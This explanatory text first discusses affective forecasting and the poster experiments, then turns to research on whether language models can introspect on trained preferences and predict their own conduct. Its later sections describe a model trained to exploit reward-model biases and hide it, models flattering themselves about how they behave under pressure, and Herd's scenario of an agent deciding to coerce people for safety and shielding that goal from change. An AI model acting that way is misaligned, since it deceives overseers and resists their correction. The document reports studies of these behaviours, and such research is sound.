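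When Levine and colleagues asked another group how they had understood the general question, at least three quarters said it was about their feelings towards the election result. The researchers then tried to make the question clearer. Before an exam, some students first predicted how they would feel about a disappointing grade and said whether it would affect their overall mood, then predicted their happiness in general. Among students who got a worse grade than they expected, the gap between forecast and report was 0.63 points for those asked the extra questions and 1.94 for those asked only the general one. The extra questions may have cleared up a misunderstanding, but asking about overall mood may also have reminded students that a grade is only one influence on it.

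Gilbert and colleagues anticipated this objection in 1998. They argued that they had asked people to predict their general happiness, so people who failed to realise that they would be thinking about other things by then were making a real mistake about the future. This is a fair reply if people understood the question, but Levine's evidence suggests that many did not.

Levine's group also combined 84 earlier studies. People overestimated by 0.80 standard deviations on average when researchers asked about their general feelings after a delay. When the question was about feelings towards the event itself, the overestimate was 0.37 after a delay and almost exactly zero immediately afterwards.

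Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the analysis left out many studies that contradicted its claim, misclassified others, miscoded some, and lumped together conditions designed to have opposite effects. By their calculations, people also overestimated their feelings about the event itself, by 0.53 after a delay and by 0.35 to 0.50 immediately afterwards. Levine, Lench and colleagues defended their coding in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013) and pointed out that the error was larger for general feelings after a delay, even without the studies designed to reduce it.

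The dispute was partly about what counts as "immediately". Levine's team tested this with a newspaper story about a child's death. People who had read only a summary predicted how bad the full story would make them feel, averaging 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Those who rated their feelings as soon as they finished the story averaged 4.33, which was not reliably different from the prediction. But the average was 3.41 among people who first answered two questions about how well written and absorbing the story was, and 2.93 among those who first watched a neutral two-minute video. A forecast can therefore look accurate or badly wrong depending on what people do in the couple of minutes before they rate their feelings.

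Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their general happiness, but they disagree about how large the error is and whether people also misjudge their feelings about the event itself. For someone deciding what to pursue, the error about general happiness matters more. Ruth may be right that thinking about the lost project would hurt. But if she gives up her weekends to avoid six months of misery, she is trying to prevent something that would not have happened anyway.

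### Exaggerated forecasts that get the order right

A forecast can be too extreme and still be useful for choosing. Suppose Ruth predicts a 2 if she loses the project and a 4 if she has to share it, and the true figures are 6 and 6.5. Both forecasts are far too low, but the outcome she would like better still has the higher forecast.

Michael Mathieu and Samuel Gosling reanalysed the raw data from earlier forecasting studies. The Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?* reports that they judged people's forecasts more favourably than is usual. Even so, according to Levine and colleagues, the average correlation between forecast and feeling across the 16 studies in that reanalysis was only 0.28. At that correlation, someone who expects to feel better than most people has about a 59 per cent chance of doing so.

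Conversely, forecasts can be right on average but poor for individuals. In the exam study, students' average forecast of how they would feel about a disappointing grade was 4.34, close to the actual average of 4.04. Yet across all the students who answered that question, forecasts and feelings correlated at only 0.31, perhaps partly because a "lower grade than expected" could mean anything from a near miss to a fail.

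The best recent evidence comes from *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026), in which 209 people in Australia predicted each evening how they would feel the next day, on scales from 0 to 100. They then reported how they felt up to nine times a day through a phone app. They overestimated their positive feelings by only two or three points. Their predictions of negative feelings matched what they remembered at the end of the day, but were about six points higher than the average of their reports during the day.

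People whose forecasts of positive feeling averaged ten points higher than other people's later reported feeling eight or nine points better. But when someone forecast ten points more than was usual for her, she felt only about three points better than usual. So people know fairly well how cheerful they generally are, but much less about which days will be good ones. Ruth needs the second kind of knowledge to choose between two projects, since her usual mood will be much the same with either. However, Moeck's participants were predicting whole days, and might do better if they compared two specific options.

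### Choosing a poster

Ruth could try to improve on her gut feeling by writing down her reasons for wanting the project. But Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) found, in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, that doing this made people less satisfied with their choices later.

The participants were 43 women at the University of Virginia. Each looked at five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh, and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, believing that nobody would read their answers. The rest wrote about their choice of university and degree. All of them rated the posters, and the experimenter then offered each woman a copy of one of her choice to keep. Each woman chose while the experimenter was out of the room, and the posters were rolled up so that the experimenter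 couldn't see which one she had taken.

Of the 21 women who hadn't analysed their reasons, 20 took the Monet or the Van Gogh. Only 14 of the 22 who had analysed them took one of these, and the other eight took a humorous poster. About 25 days later, another experimenter reached 40 of the women by telephone. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what price they would sell it for. The women who had analysed their reasons were about 0.7 standard deviations less satisfied. With 20 women in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.4.

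Wilson and colleagues think the exercise misled the women because some merits are easier to put into words than others. Most people can explain why a cat on a rope is funny more easily than they can explain what is good about a Monet. The women gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them. Their ratings then followed the reasons they had given, with an average correlation of 0.93. Over the next few weeks they presumably forgot the reasons and went back to seeing posters as they usually did.

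If this is right, the women who listed reasons and took a humorous poster should have been the least satisfied, and they were, though only six of them answered the telephone. Among the women who took an art poster, those who had listed reasons were also somewhat less satisfied, which the explanation doesn't predict. Perhaps some of them had switched from one painting to the other.

### Jams, courses and experts

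Two earlier experiments used experts' opinions as the criterion. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students rate brands of strawberry jam. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams correlated at 0.55 with those of professional tasters, according to Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis*. Students who analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with the professionals. In the second experiment, 243 students considered which courses to take. The choices of those who analysed their reasons agreed less with the evaluations of students who had already taken the courses.

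These results are little evidence of whether the students knew what they wanted, because a student who prefers a jam that professionals dislike isn't wrong about her own taste. Wilson and colleagues make this point themselves, which is why they gave the women posters to keep and later asked how satisfied they were.

The experiments support one another, but Wilson worked on all of them, and the jam and poster studies were small. Independent replications with several hundred people would give a much better estimate of the effect's size. They should also test whether the result depends on the choice of posters. Listing reasons might have had the opposite effect if the researchers had chosen an abstract painting that was easy to praise but hard to like.

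### A false report or a brief change of taste

A woman who listed her reasons and took the cat poster may have preferred the Monet all along, but inferred from her reasons that she liked the cat better. Or the reasons may have changed her preference, so that she did like the cat better until they faded from her mind.

Wilson and colleagues favour the explanation that listing reasons temporarily changed the women's preferences. The women who had listed reasons rated their chosen poster at least as highly as the others rated theirs, so they don't seem to have been dissatisfied at the time. They also chose in private, so they were probably not just trying to look consistent. However, a woman who had sincerely misjudged her own taste would have given the same high rating and taken the same poster. Nobody measured the women's preferences before the exercise or in the weeks between the choice and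 the telephone call.

To separate the two explanations, experimenters would need a sign of preference that doesn't depend on the woman's opinion of her own taste. They could secretly record how long she looks at each poster while she waits, before she lists her reasons, just afterwards, and a week later. If listing reasons changes her preference, she should start looking longer at the cat and then gradually return to the Monet. If it only distorts her report, she should look longer at the Monet throughout, even while she says she prefers the cat. Experimenters could also ask how she feels about the cat poster once it is at home. If her preference changed, she should enjoy it for a few days before she tires of it, but if only her report was wrong, she should be disappointed from the first evening.

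Either result would be a problem for anyone who hopes to discover a desire by thinking about reasons. On Moran's account, a person can settle what she wants by deciding what is worth wanting. If the women did settle what they wanted this way, many of them had apparently changed their minds within a month.

### When reasons help

Listing reasons does harm only when the reasons that come to mind conflict with what a person felt at first, so Wilson and colleagues don't conclude that people should stop thinking about their choices. There are only a few plausible reasons for liking a can opener, and they are probably the real ones. The homes in Morris's study were similar, because the table already described in words everything that could matter.

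Knowledge seems to protect people as well. Women who had taken more art courses were hardly less satisfied after listing reasons, while those who had taken fewer were much less satisfied. This difference could have been due to chance. In an earlier experiment on political opinions, only people who knew little about politics changed their views after explaining them. Those who knew more gave reasons that fitted what they already thought.

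Reasoning can also help by changing a reaction that a person would rather not have, such as fear of public speaking or racial prejudice.

Wilson and colleagues add that paying attention to a feeling without trying to explain it doesn't disturb people's attitudes in the same way. Katherine did this when she lingered over the baby clothes. But she then asked what was causing her feelings, and her answer may have depended on which causes were easiest to put into words. She could guard against this by setting her conclusion aside for a few weeks, until she has forgotten her reasons, and then checking whether a second child still appeals to her.

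## Language models asked about preferences they were trained to have

The poster experiment couldn't show whether listing reasons changed the women's taste or only their opinion of it. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a language model to have a preference, checking that the preference affects its choices, and then asking the model about it.

A language model is a program that learns from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, and uses those predictions to write answers. It stores what it learns in millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, which changes the parameters so that the model's answers become more like those examples.

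### Choosing a flat for Macbeth

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, a task much like the one in which people chose homes and films. They invented tastes for 100 characters, each of whom chose among options of one kind, such as flats for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor. The options differed on five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100.

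Suppose Macbeth's weight is 60 for natural light and −40 for ceiling height, so he likes light and dislikes high ceilings. As in the simple model of Leila's choices, he takes the option with the higher weighted total. The researchers generated 50 choices this way for each character and fine-tuned both models on all 5,000. The examples showed each character's choice but not the weights.

The researchers then gave the models new pairs of options and inferred from their choices how heavily they weighted each attribute. These weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked. In fresh conversations, the researchers showed the models more pairs and asked them to report their weights without stating a choice. The reported weights correlated with those inferred from the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

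Guessing from common sense can't explain this result. Most people like bright flats with high ceilings, but the weights were random, so Macbeth was as likely to dislike both as to like them. When the researchers asked the original models, which hadn't learned the characters' tastes, the same questions, the answers correlated with the trained models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The trained models also couldn't infer their tastes from their earlier choices, because the conversations in which they reported their weights contained none.

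An outsider could still learn more about these preferences than the models reported. Singh and colleagues point out that anyone who can give a model enough choices can estimate its preference weights from the answers, which is how Plunkett's group measured them. The model has privileged access only compared with an observer who sees a single conversation.

Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to report more accurately. They fine-tuned them on the correct weights for 50 of the characters, tested them on the other 50, and then swapped the two halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

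This training also improved reports about preferences the models had not been trained to have. The models chose for 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, and then reported the weights they were using. The training raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Guessing is harder to rule out here, though. A model uses general ideas about what Jean Valjean would like to choose his cereal, and it could use the same ideas to guess its weights. The training may also have taught the models how to use the scale from −100 to 100.

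These are preferences only in a limited sense. A model that picks the flat with the lower ceiling for Macbeth tends to choose that way when asked, but it doesn't seek out low ceilings.

### Tendencies nobody had described

Plunkett's group built on an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues published earlier in 2025 as *Tell me about yourself*. Betley's group fine-tuned models on examples of a broad tendency, such as taking risks or writing insecure code, without describing the tendency. The models could then describe it when asked.

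*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. It asked them questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" Even after a very limited form of fine-tuning, the models' answers matched the trained tendency 100 per cent of the time for risky choices and 85 per cent for insecure code.

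In another part of the experiment, models learned to play a game in which they had to get the other player to say a secret word without saying it themselves. The researchers later asked which word the model wanted the user to say, sometimes requesting a definition or a film title instead of the word. The answers fitted the secret word 66 per cent of the time when it was "ring" and 56 per cent when it was "spring".

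Bozoukov and colleagues got almost the same answers without fine-tuning the model, by adding one fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, takes a similar result from another group as a sign that such self-descriptions come at least partly from introspection. But a pattern that pushes a model towards risk might plausibly make it both choose the gamble and answer "risk" when asked which it prefers. Its answer would then match its choice even without introspection.

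### Habits without the goal behind them

Models often fail to describe what they have learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, found that models described behaviours installed in them less than 10 per cent of the time, whatever their size. The researchers then trained an introspection adapter, a small set of extra parameters, on hundreds of models with known behaviours so that each model would describe its own. When tested on behaviours that were not in the adapter's training, a model with 0.6 billion parameters and the adapter described them correctly 37.7 per cent of the time, and one with 14 billion 77.3 per cent of the time.

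One of their tests bears on underlying goals. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and to conceal this. The model had picked up dozens of habits that served this aim. Across 100 questions, it reported 2 of 52 habits without the adapter and 16 with it. It never reported that it was trying to get high scores. Ruth might similarly notice that she accepts every project, stays late and gives advice nobody asked for, without seeing that she wants to be needed. But Shenoy's group had trained the adapter to report only one behaviour per model, so it had little chance to learn to identify a purpose behind several.

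Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that when the adapter missed a behaviour, it consistently named a wrong one instead. Their own adapter detected all seven behaviours they tested and reported about half as many false ones, but it also requires the model's fine-tuning data.

### Remembering a fact or observing a decision

A report can be accurate without coming from the process it describes. Training on Macbeth's choices may have given the model a stored fact, such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", which it repeats when asked. Or the model may monitor its own decision process and report what it finds. A stored fact can go out of date, as when a man who has always called himself cautious keeps saying so after he starts to gamble.

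Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, explain why this is hard to test. Researchers change something inside a model and see whether its reports change to match. But the intervention might alter the reports directly rather than through the altered state, which Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing. Betley's group had raised the same possibility about their own results, that the tendency and the self-description might be "two different effects of the same training data".

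*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes models that picked up broad harmful tendencies from fine-tuning and were then trained further to correct them. Their self-descriptions shifted after the correction, as they should if the models were monitoring themselves. But the second round of training could have updated a stored fact about their behaviour along with the behaviour itself, so the shift doesn't settle whether the models were monitoring themselves or recalling that fact.

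In practice, the difference matters most in unfamiliar situations. Training can't teach a model how it will behave in every setting, but a model that could observe its own decisions might describe them accurately even in settings its training never covered.

### Injected concepts

Lindsey, of the AI company Anthropic, tried to avoid causal bypassing by altering a model's internal state while it answered. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. To find the pattern for "bread", for example, Lindsey would record the activations just before the model answered a request to talk about bread, and subtract the average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything. Nothing in the text indicated whether he had injected a concept or which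 one.

At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, noticed and correctly named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept. Without an injection, Opus 4.1 never claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

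A commenter on Morris and Plunkett's post suggested another explanation. An injection might incline a model to talk about bread, and the model might then claim to have detected a thought when it hadn't, since that would let it mention bread. Lindsey tested this by telling the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so that it could mention bread either way. It still detected 18 per cent of the injections in 50 trials. The commenter considered this decent evidence but wanted more experiments.

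Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one with swapped photographs. He asked Opus 4.1 to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, but filled in its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If he had injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, it more often claimed that it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the pattern after the answer had no similar effect. The model therefore seems to judge whether it meant a word partly from its earlier activations, so altering them can mislead it.

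### Detecting that something is unusual

Lindsey's main experiment compared ordinary trials only with trials in which he had injected a concept. A model could therefore do well by detecting something odd, without recognising that anyone had altered its internal state. Lindsey had suggested that a mechanism for detecting anomalies might explain his results.

Singh and colleagues tested this by adding a third kind of trial. They left the activations alone and put an instruction in the text, telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. They couldn't alter Claude's activations, so they used open models. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's result but often classified the new trials as injections. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama performed close to chance,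 while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. A third model, Gemma-3-27B, also largely reproduced the original result but failed the harder test.

Singh's group concludes that success in Lindsey's experiment doesn't establish introspection, but they don't conclude that models are incapable of it. They add that even a model that passed their own test might not be monitoring itself. An alarm that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large could detect injections reliably without representing its own states.

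The wrong answers also suggest that models detect an injection without knowing what it contains. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large open models. At the best layer for each task, one of the models, Qwen3-235B, noticed 54 per cent of injections but correctly named only 14 per cent. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may notice that something has affected them and then make up an account of what it was. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) likewise found that models detect and identify injections through largely separate mechanisms.

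Some models can nevertheless tell where an alteration occurred. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, showed models ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them, or at none. The text was identical either way. Three models named the altered position 54, 44 and 66 per cent of the time on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. However, one of them also reported a change in an average of 37 per cent of trials where there was none. The researchers used the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier tests, so the accuracy figures are probably higher than for concepts in general.

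When Zou's group put the concept's name in the list instead of injecting the concept, the models seldom pointed to it. This partly answers Singh's objection, although an extra noun in a list is much less strange than an instruction to be obsessed with the concept. Zou and colleagues also argue that noticing an anomaly in one's own activations can be a form of introspection, so their dispute with Singh's group is partly about what counts as introspection.

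None of these experiments injected a preference. They show at most that a model can sometimes report a change in its internal state. It would also need this ability to learn about its preferences by monitoring its decisions.

### Whether choosing and reporting share machinery

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked inside language models for signs of how they produced their reports in the task about fictional characters. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters to make choices but not to report their preferences.

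Models of every size learned to choose well, but in the main comparison only the largest learned to report its installed preferences accurately, and only late in training. At an early stage, the weights inferred from its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with the weights it was using at only about 0.25. With more training, these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83. A model can therefore acquire a preference well before it can describe it. In two of the smaller models, the reports tended to contradict the choices, and the researchers don't know why.

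Switching off parts of what the largest model had learned suggested that information about its preferences had moved to earlier layers during training. Atkinson and colleagues think that the mechanisms for putting things into words could use the information only once it was in those earlier layers. In support of this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model that normally couldn't report accurately. Its reports became much more accurate.

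They then built 32 matched pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new character's tastes from the same examples and chose equally well, but the one that started from the early version of the large model reported its preferences badly, while the one that started from the late version reported them accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. They compared the two sets of estimates with a similarity score that is 1 if the same components matter in the same proportions and 0 if the sets are unrelated. The average was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, a difference clearly larger than chance would produce.

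In a further test that didn't rely on these similarity scores, the researchers switched on only the components that mattered most for choosing and measured how much of the model's reporting returned, then did the reverse. Models that reported their preferences accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same amount.

The method is better at comparing groups than at judging a single model, because the similarity scores varied widely. If both groups' scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen accurate reporter would have a higher score than a randomly chosen inaccurate one about 82 per cent of the time. All the accurate models came from the late version, so the additional training might have changed them in other ways that affected the scores. Across 100 characters within a single model, similarity and accuracy were only weakly correlated (0.20). The preferences were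 also very simple, since each was just five weights added together.

The researchers repeated part of the work with Google's Gemma-4 models. A large Gemma model that reported accurately also depended on its earlier layers, but its reports didn't lag behind its choices as Qwen's had.

Some models in the accurate group had low similarity scores. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", one that gives the right answer through a process unconnected with its choices. If so, comparing its answers with its choices would never reveal this, though its answers might become wrong if its preferences changed.

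Shared machinery suggests that a report depends on the preference itself and not on a separate stored description, but it doesn't show that the model observes itself deciding. A cashier who uses one price list both to charge customers and to quote prices will quote what she charges, without having to watch herself at the till. A model asked how much ceiling height matters to Macbeth could similarly consult what it has learned about which flats suit him. That would be close to Alex Byrne's rule, on which people learn what they want by considering which options are desirable.

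### Reports of feelings

Claude sometimes described an injected thought as "overly intense" or said it stood out unnaturally. Lindsey could check only whether Claude had noticed the injection and named the right concept, and he warns that the rest of its description may be embellishment.

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested reports of this kind by asking eight open models to rate, from 0 to 9, how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were, and measuring an internal pattern associated with each state. Even among the cases where pattern and rating were reliably related, the pattern before the question accounted for an average of only 2 per cent of the variation in ratings, compared with 13.6 per cent for the pattern just after it. The question changed the pattern considerably, and so did a question about the length of the model's last reply. A rating may therefore describe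 the model's state after the question more than its state before, which is what the researcher wanted to know. The experiment didn't cover preferences, but it is a reason to check whether asking about a preference alters it.

Neither an accurate report nor shared machinery shows whether a model consciously experiences any of these states. Lindsey says his results might count as evidence of access consciousness, meaning that information is available for reasoning and report, but that they don't directly address whether the model has subjective experience. A model's statements about its experience are also weak evidence. At one setting in Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, an injected concept led Qwen to claim in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands.

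## Language models asked to predict their own conduct

Researchers could check what a model reported about Macbeth's taste in flats because they had chosen that taste. Nobody chose most of a model's other tendencies, such as how readily it gives up a correct answer when a user objects, so researchers have to measure what the model does to check its reports about them. They also have to make sure that the model isn't just describing how language models behave in general.

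### Predicting a single answer

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to answer questions about their own replies to hypothetical prompts. For example, a question might ask what the second letter of a model's reply would be if it had to continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would have written "Fuji", the right answer was "u". The models had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning.

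After training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, Llama 70B predicted its behaviour on new kinds of task correctly 48.5 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, a more capable model, trained on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour but predicted Llama correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama did (49.4 per cent against 36.6), so the difference wasn't due to one model being more capable. This is like comparing Ruth with her colleague when both have the same record.

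The researchers then trained GPT-4o to answer more like a different model, without training it on any new questions about itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4 per cent of the time and the old one 21.7 per cent. Predictions based on a stored description of its former behaviour wouldn't have changed in this way. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by working out internally what it would say and then reading off the second letter.

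Self-simulation would also explain where the method failed. Models couldn't predict the tone of a film review they would write, perhaps because a whole review is too long to work out internally before answering. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer if the user asked "Are you sure?", which matters more in practice. Llama predicted its own response correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5 per cent of the time.

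Later experiments with the same design have had mixed results. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models learned to explain their own internal processing better than other models, even more capable ones, learned to explain it. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that when two small models were trained to predict how their own answers would change in altered circumstances, each predicted its own changes no better than the other model did after training on the same data.

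### How often a model gives way

A model could predict one answer perfectly without knowing how it tends to behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested knowledge of tendencies directly. One of their nine tests used multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. When the model answered correctly, a simulated user insisted that another option was right. The researchers recorded how often the model gave up its correct answer in each subject.

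They then asked the model to predict those rates. In the simplest version, they described the situation and asked how many times out of 100 the model would change its answer. Llama-3.3-70B predicted zero for every subject, but it did change its answers, more often in some subjects than in others.

The main score was the correlation between predicted and actual rates. Suppose a model gives way on 10 per cent of law questions, 30 per cent of chemistry questions and 50 per cent of virology questions, and predicts 5, 10 and 20 per cent. The correlation is 0.98 because the predictions rise with the actual rates, even though they are 18 points too low on average. If the model predicts zero for every subject, its predictions don't show where it is weakest, and the researchers counted that as a correlation of zero.

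The other tests covered such things as lying under pressure, treating loan or job applicants differently by race or sex, and breaking an airline's rules when a customer demanded it. The researchers used nine models from six laboratories and ran three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made twelve entries. These are the average correlations with what the models did:

| What the question included | The model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
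|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The model predicted its own behaviour more accurately when it saw the exact items. Its predictions were no more accurate when it was asked about itself than when it was asked about "capable AI agents in general", and other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour better than its own answers did.

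The figure of 0.35 makes the models look worse than they are, because averaging several models' answers cancels out some of their individual mistakes. A fairer comparison uses one model's answers at a time. Those answers correlated at 0.27 with that model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour, so they contained almost no information specific to the model that gave them.

### Whether there was anything to know

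If all models behaved alike, a description of AI in general would correctly describe each one. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each model's behaviour was specific to that model. Suppose the average behaviour of other models correlates with a model's behaviour at 0.6, and measurement noise would limit even a perfect predictor to a correlation of 0.9. Then 1 − (0.6/0.9)², or about 56 per cent, of the reliable variation in the model's behaviour is specific to it.

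The estimates ranged from about 4 per cent for which exam subjects a model finds hard to about 97 per cent for when it breaks the airline's rules, so there was often plenty for a model to know about its own conduct. But the airline test scored each model on only seven situations, so its correlations are very rough. The models also received only the start of each customer conversation, and even a person who knows herself well might not foresee how a long argument will end. The results are more convincing for tests with a single question or a short exchange, where the model had all the relevant information.

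The models may have known more than they admitted. To check, the researchers used a technique from surveys on embarrassing subjects. They showed a model a list of actions, sometimes including an embarrassing one, and asked only how many it would take. The difference between the counts with and without the embarrassing action gives an estimate of how often the model would take it, without the model having to admit to it. In the six smaller models, these estimates did not correlate with behaviour. Slang and other changes of wording sometimes produced more admissions, but only one model's admissions became more informative.

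After the researchers allowed for how other models behaved, a model's predictions from the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with its behaviour (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). This could be a trace of self-knowledge, or the model may only have read the questions well.

Blandfort and Pawar showed six models a record of past behaviour and asked for predictions about new situations. The models did about as well with their own record (0.24) as with another model's (0.25).

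### A flattering answer

Models mostly predicted better results for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six tests where a high rate meant bad behaviour, they predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves, or 9 points lower when shown the exact test items. They also predicted higher scores for themselves on the exam questions.

The wording of the questions may explain part of this. A model asked what it would do often replied with a rule, such as "I would not", which amounted to an estimate of zero. The same model was more likely to estimate a frequency when asked about AI agents in general. Similarly, Ruth might say "I don't take on extra projects" to state her intention, and a colleague would be wrong to treat it as a forecast.

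Models' flattering predictions about themselves were sometimes more accurate than their predictions about AI in general. In a test that awarded the most points for a wrong answer, models understated how often they would choose that answer by only 2 percentage points when asked about themselves, but overstated it by 31 when asked about AI in general. Across all the tests, the average error was about the same for both questions (25 and 27 percentage points). Asking a model about AI in general therefore removes some of the flattery but doesn't give a much better estimate of how the model will behave.

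### Larger models and further training

Three of the models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were much more capable than the rest. On the four tests that allowed a comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for these three than for the smaller models. The confidence interval is −0.12 to 0.17, so a moderate improvement is still possible. Across all twelve entries, models that scored higher on the exam questions tended to describe themselves better, but with so few models this could easily be chance.

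Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach four models about themselves by fine-tuning them on their own records. They showed each model several questions of one kind and trained it to state how often it would answer "yes" to such questions. They then tested how well it could predict a related tendency, to endorse a behaviour more often when that means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". All four models predicted the size of this tendency better than before, and Llama's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.93.

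But the training also changed the tendency, by about 27 percentage points in Llama and 4 in DeepSeek. A model's reports and its behaviour depend on the same parameters, so training that alters one can alter the other. Similarly, if Ruth learned a list of every project she had ever accepted and was so embarrassed that she refused the next three, the list would no longer describe her. Researchers therefore have to measure a model's behaviour again after such training, and perhaps repeat the training and measurement until the behaviour stops changing.

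The models learned little about other tendencies. Their reports improved on the test of bias between applicants, even after accounting for how training had made their behaviour more like that of other models. Their reports did not improve consistently on giving way to users or on exam performance.

### Why Macbeth's ceilings were easier

These results seem hard to reconcile with those from the models that reported how much weight Macbeth gave to light and ceiling height. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can learn to report only what is present in its activations when it answers. This would let it predict its answer to a single prompt while processing that prompt, but not a rate across hundreds of situations, which isn't present in any one of them. In support, they report that when they repeated the training used by Binder and colleagues, Llama's predictions of single answers rose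 from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent correct, while the correlation for its reports about broader tendencies rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Macbeth's dislike of high ceilings also appears only over many choices. One difference is that the dislike is simple enough for training to store as a single fact. How often a model gives way depends on how well it knows the subject, how tempting the other answer is and how the user objects, and its training may not have combined these factors. People are also better at reporting which features of a home swayed them than at predicting which days will be good.

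The comparisons also differed in difficulty. The models that could describe Macbeth's tastes were compared with models that had never seen his choices, and another model trained on those choices might have described his tastes just as well. Models may also be credited or blamed for how they respond to a pushy user, but not for their taste in ceilings.

The correlations in *Strangers to Themselves* measure whether a model can predict in which situations it behaves worse, not whether it can detect how it differs from others overall. A model could fail at such predictions and still detect a large change in its general character, as the models did in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* after training had made them broadly harmful.

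### An agent that asks what its goals are

The models in these experiments answered researchers' questions. Seth Herd, who studied the neuroscience of decision-making before turning to AI alignment, argues in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* that more capable agents will start asking such questions without being prompted.

Herd imagines an agent assembling reviews of a product. After sorting real reviews from fake ones, it asks why it was doing that. It needed to judge the product, and it was judging the product because a user asked. Usually it will stop there and hand over the results. But it has learned that checking the purpose of a task prevents wasted work, and the same habit could lead it to ask why it does what users ask.

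Herd accepts that a goal gives an agent no reason to question it, since an agent that wants to fetch the coffee won't fetch it if it talks itself into wanting something else. But Herd argues that an agent can also easily fail at a goal it has misunderstood. A language model's goals are implicit in billions of parameters, and neither the model nor its makers know exactly what they are, so trying to clarify them would be useful.

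The agent might conclude that its goal is to be helpful and honest, as its makers intended. But it might instead decide that "helpfulness" has only meant acting on whatever text came before, which doesn't require a human. Or it might decide that preventing harm matters most, and that people must be forced to be safe. All these goals could fit its behaviour in training equally well, just as wanting company and wanting rest both fitted Omar's pleasant evenings. An agent that can remember its conclusion might then protect the goal from later change, because it won't achieve a goal it abandons.

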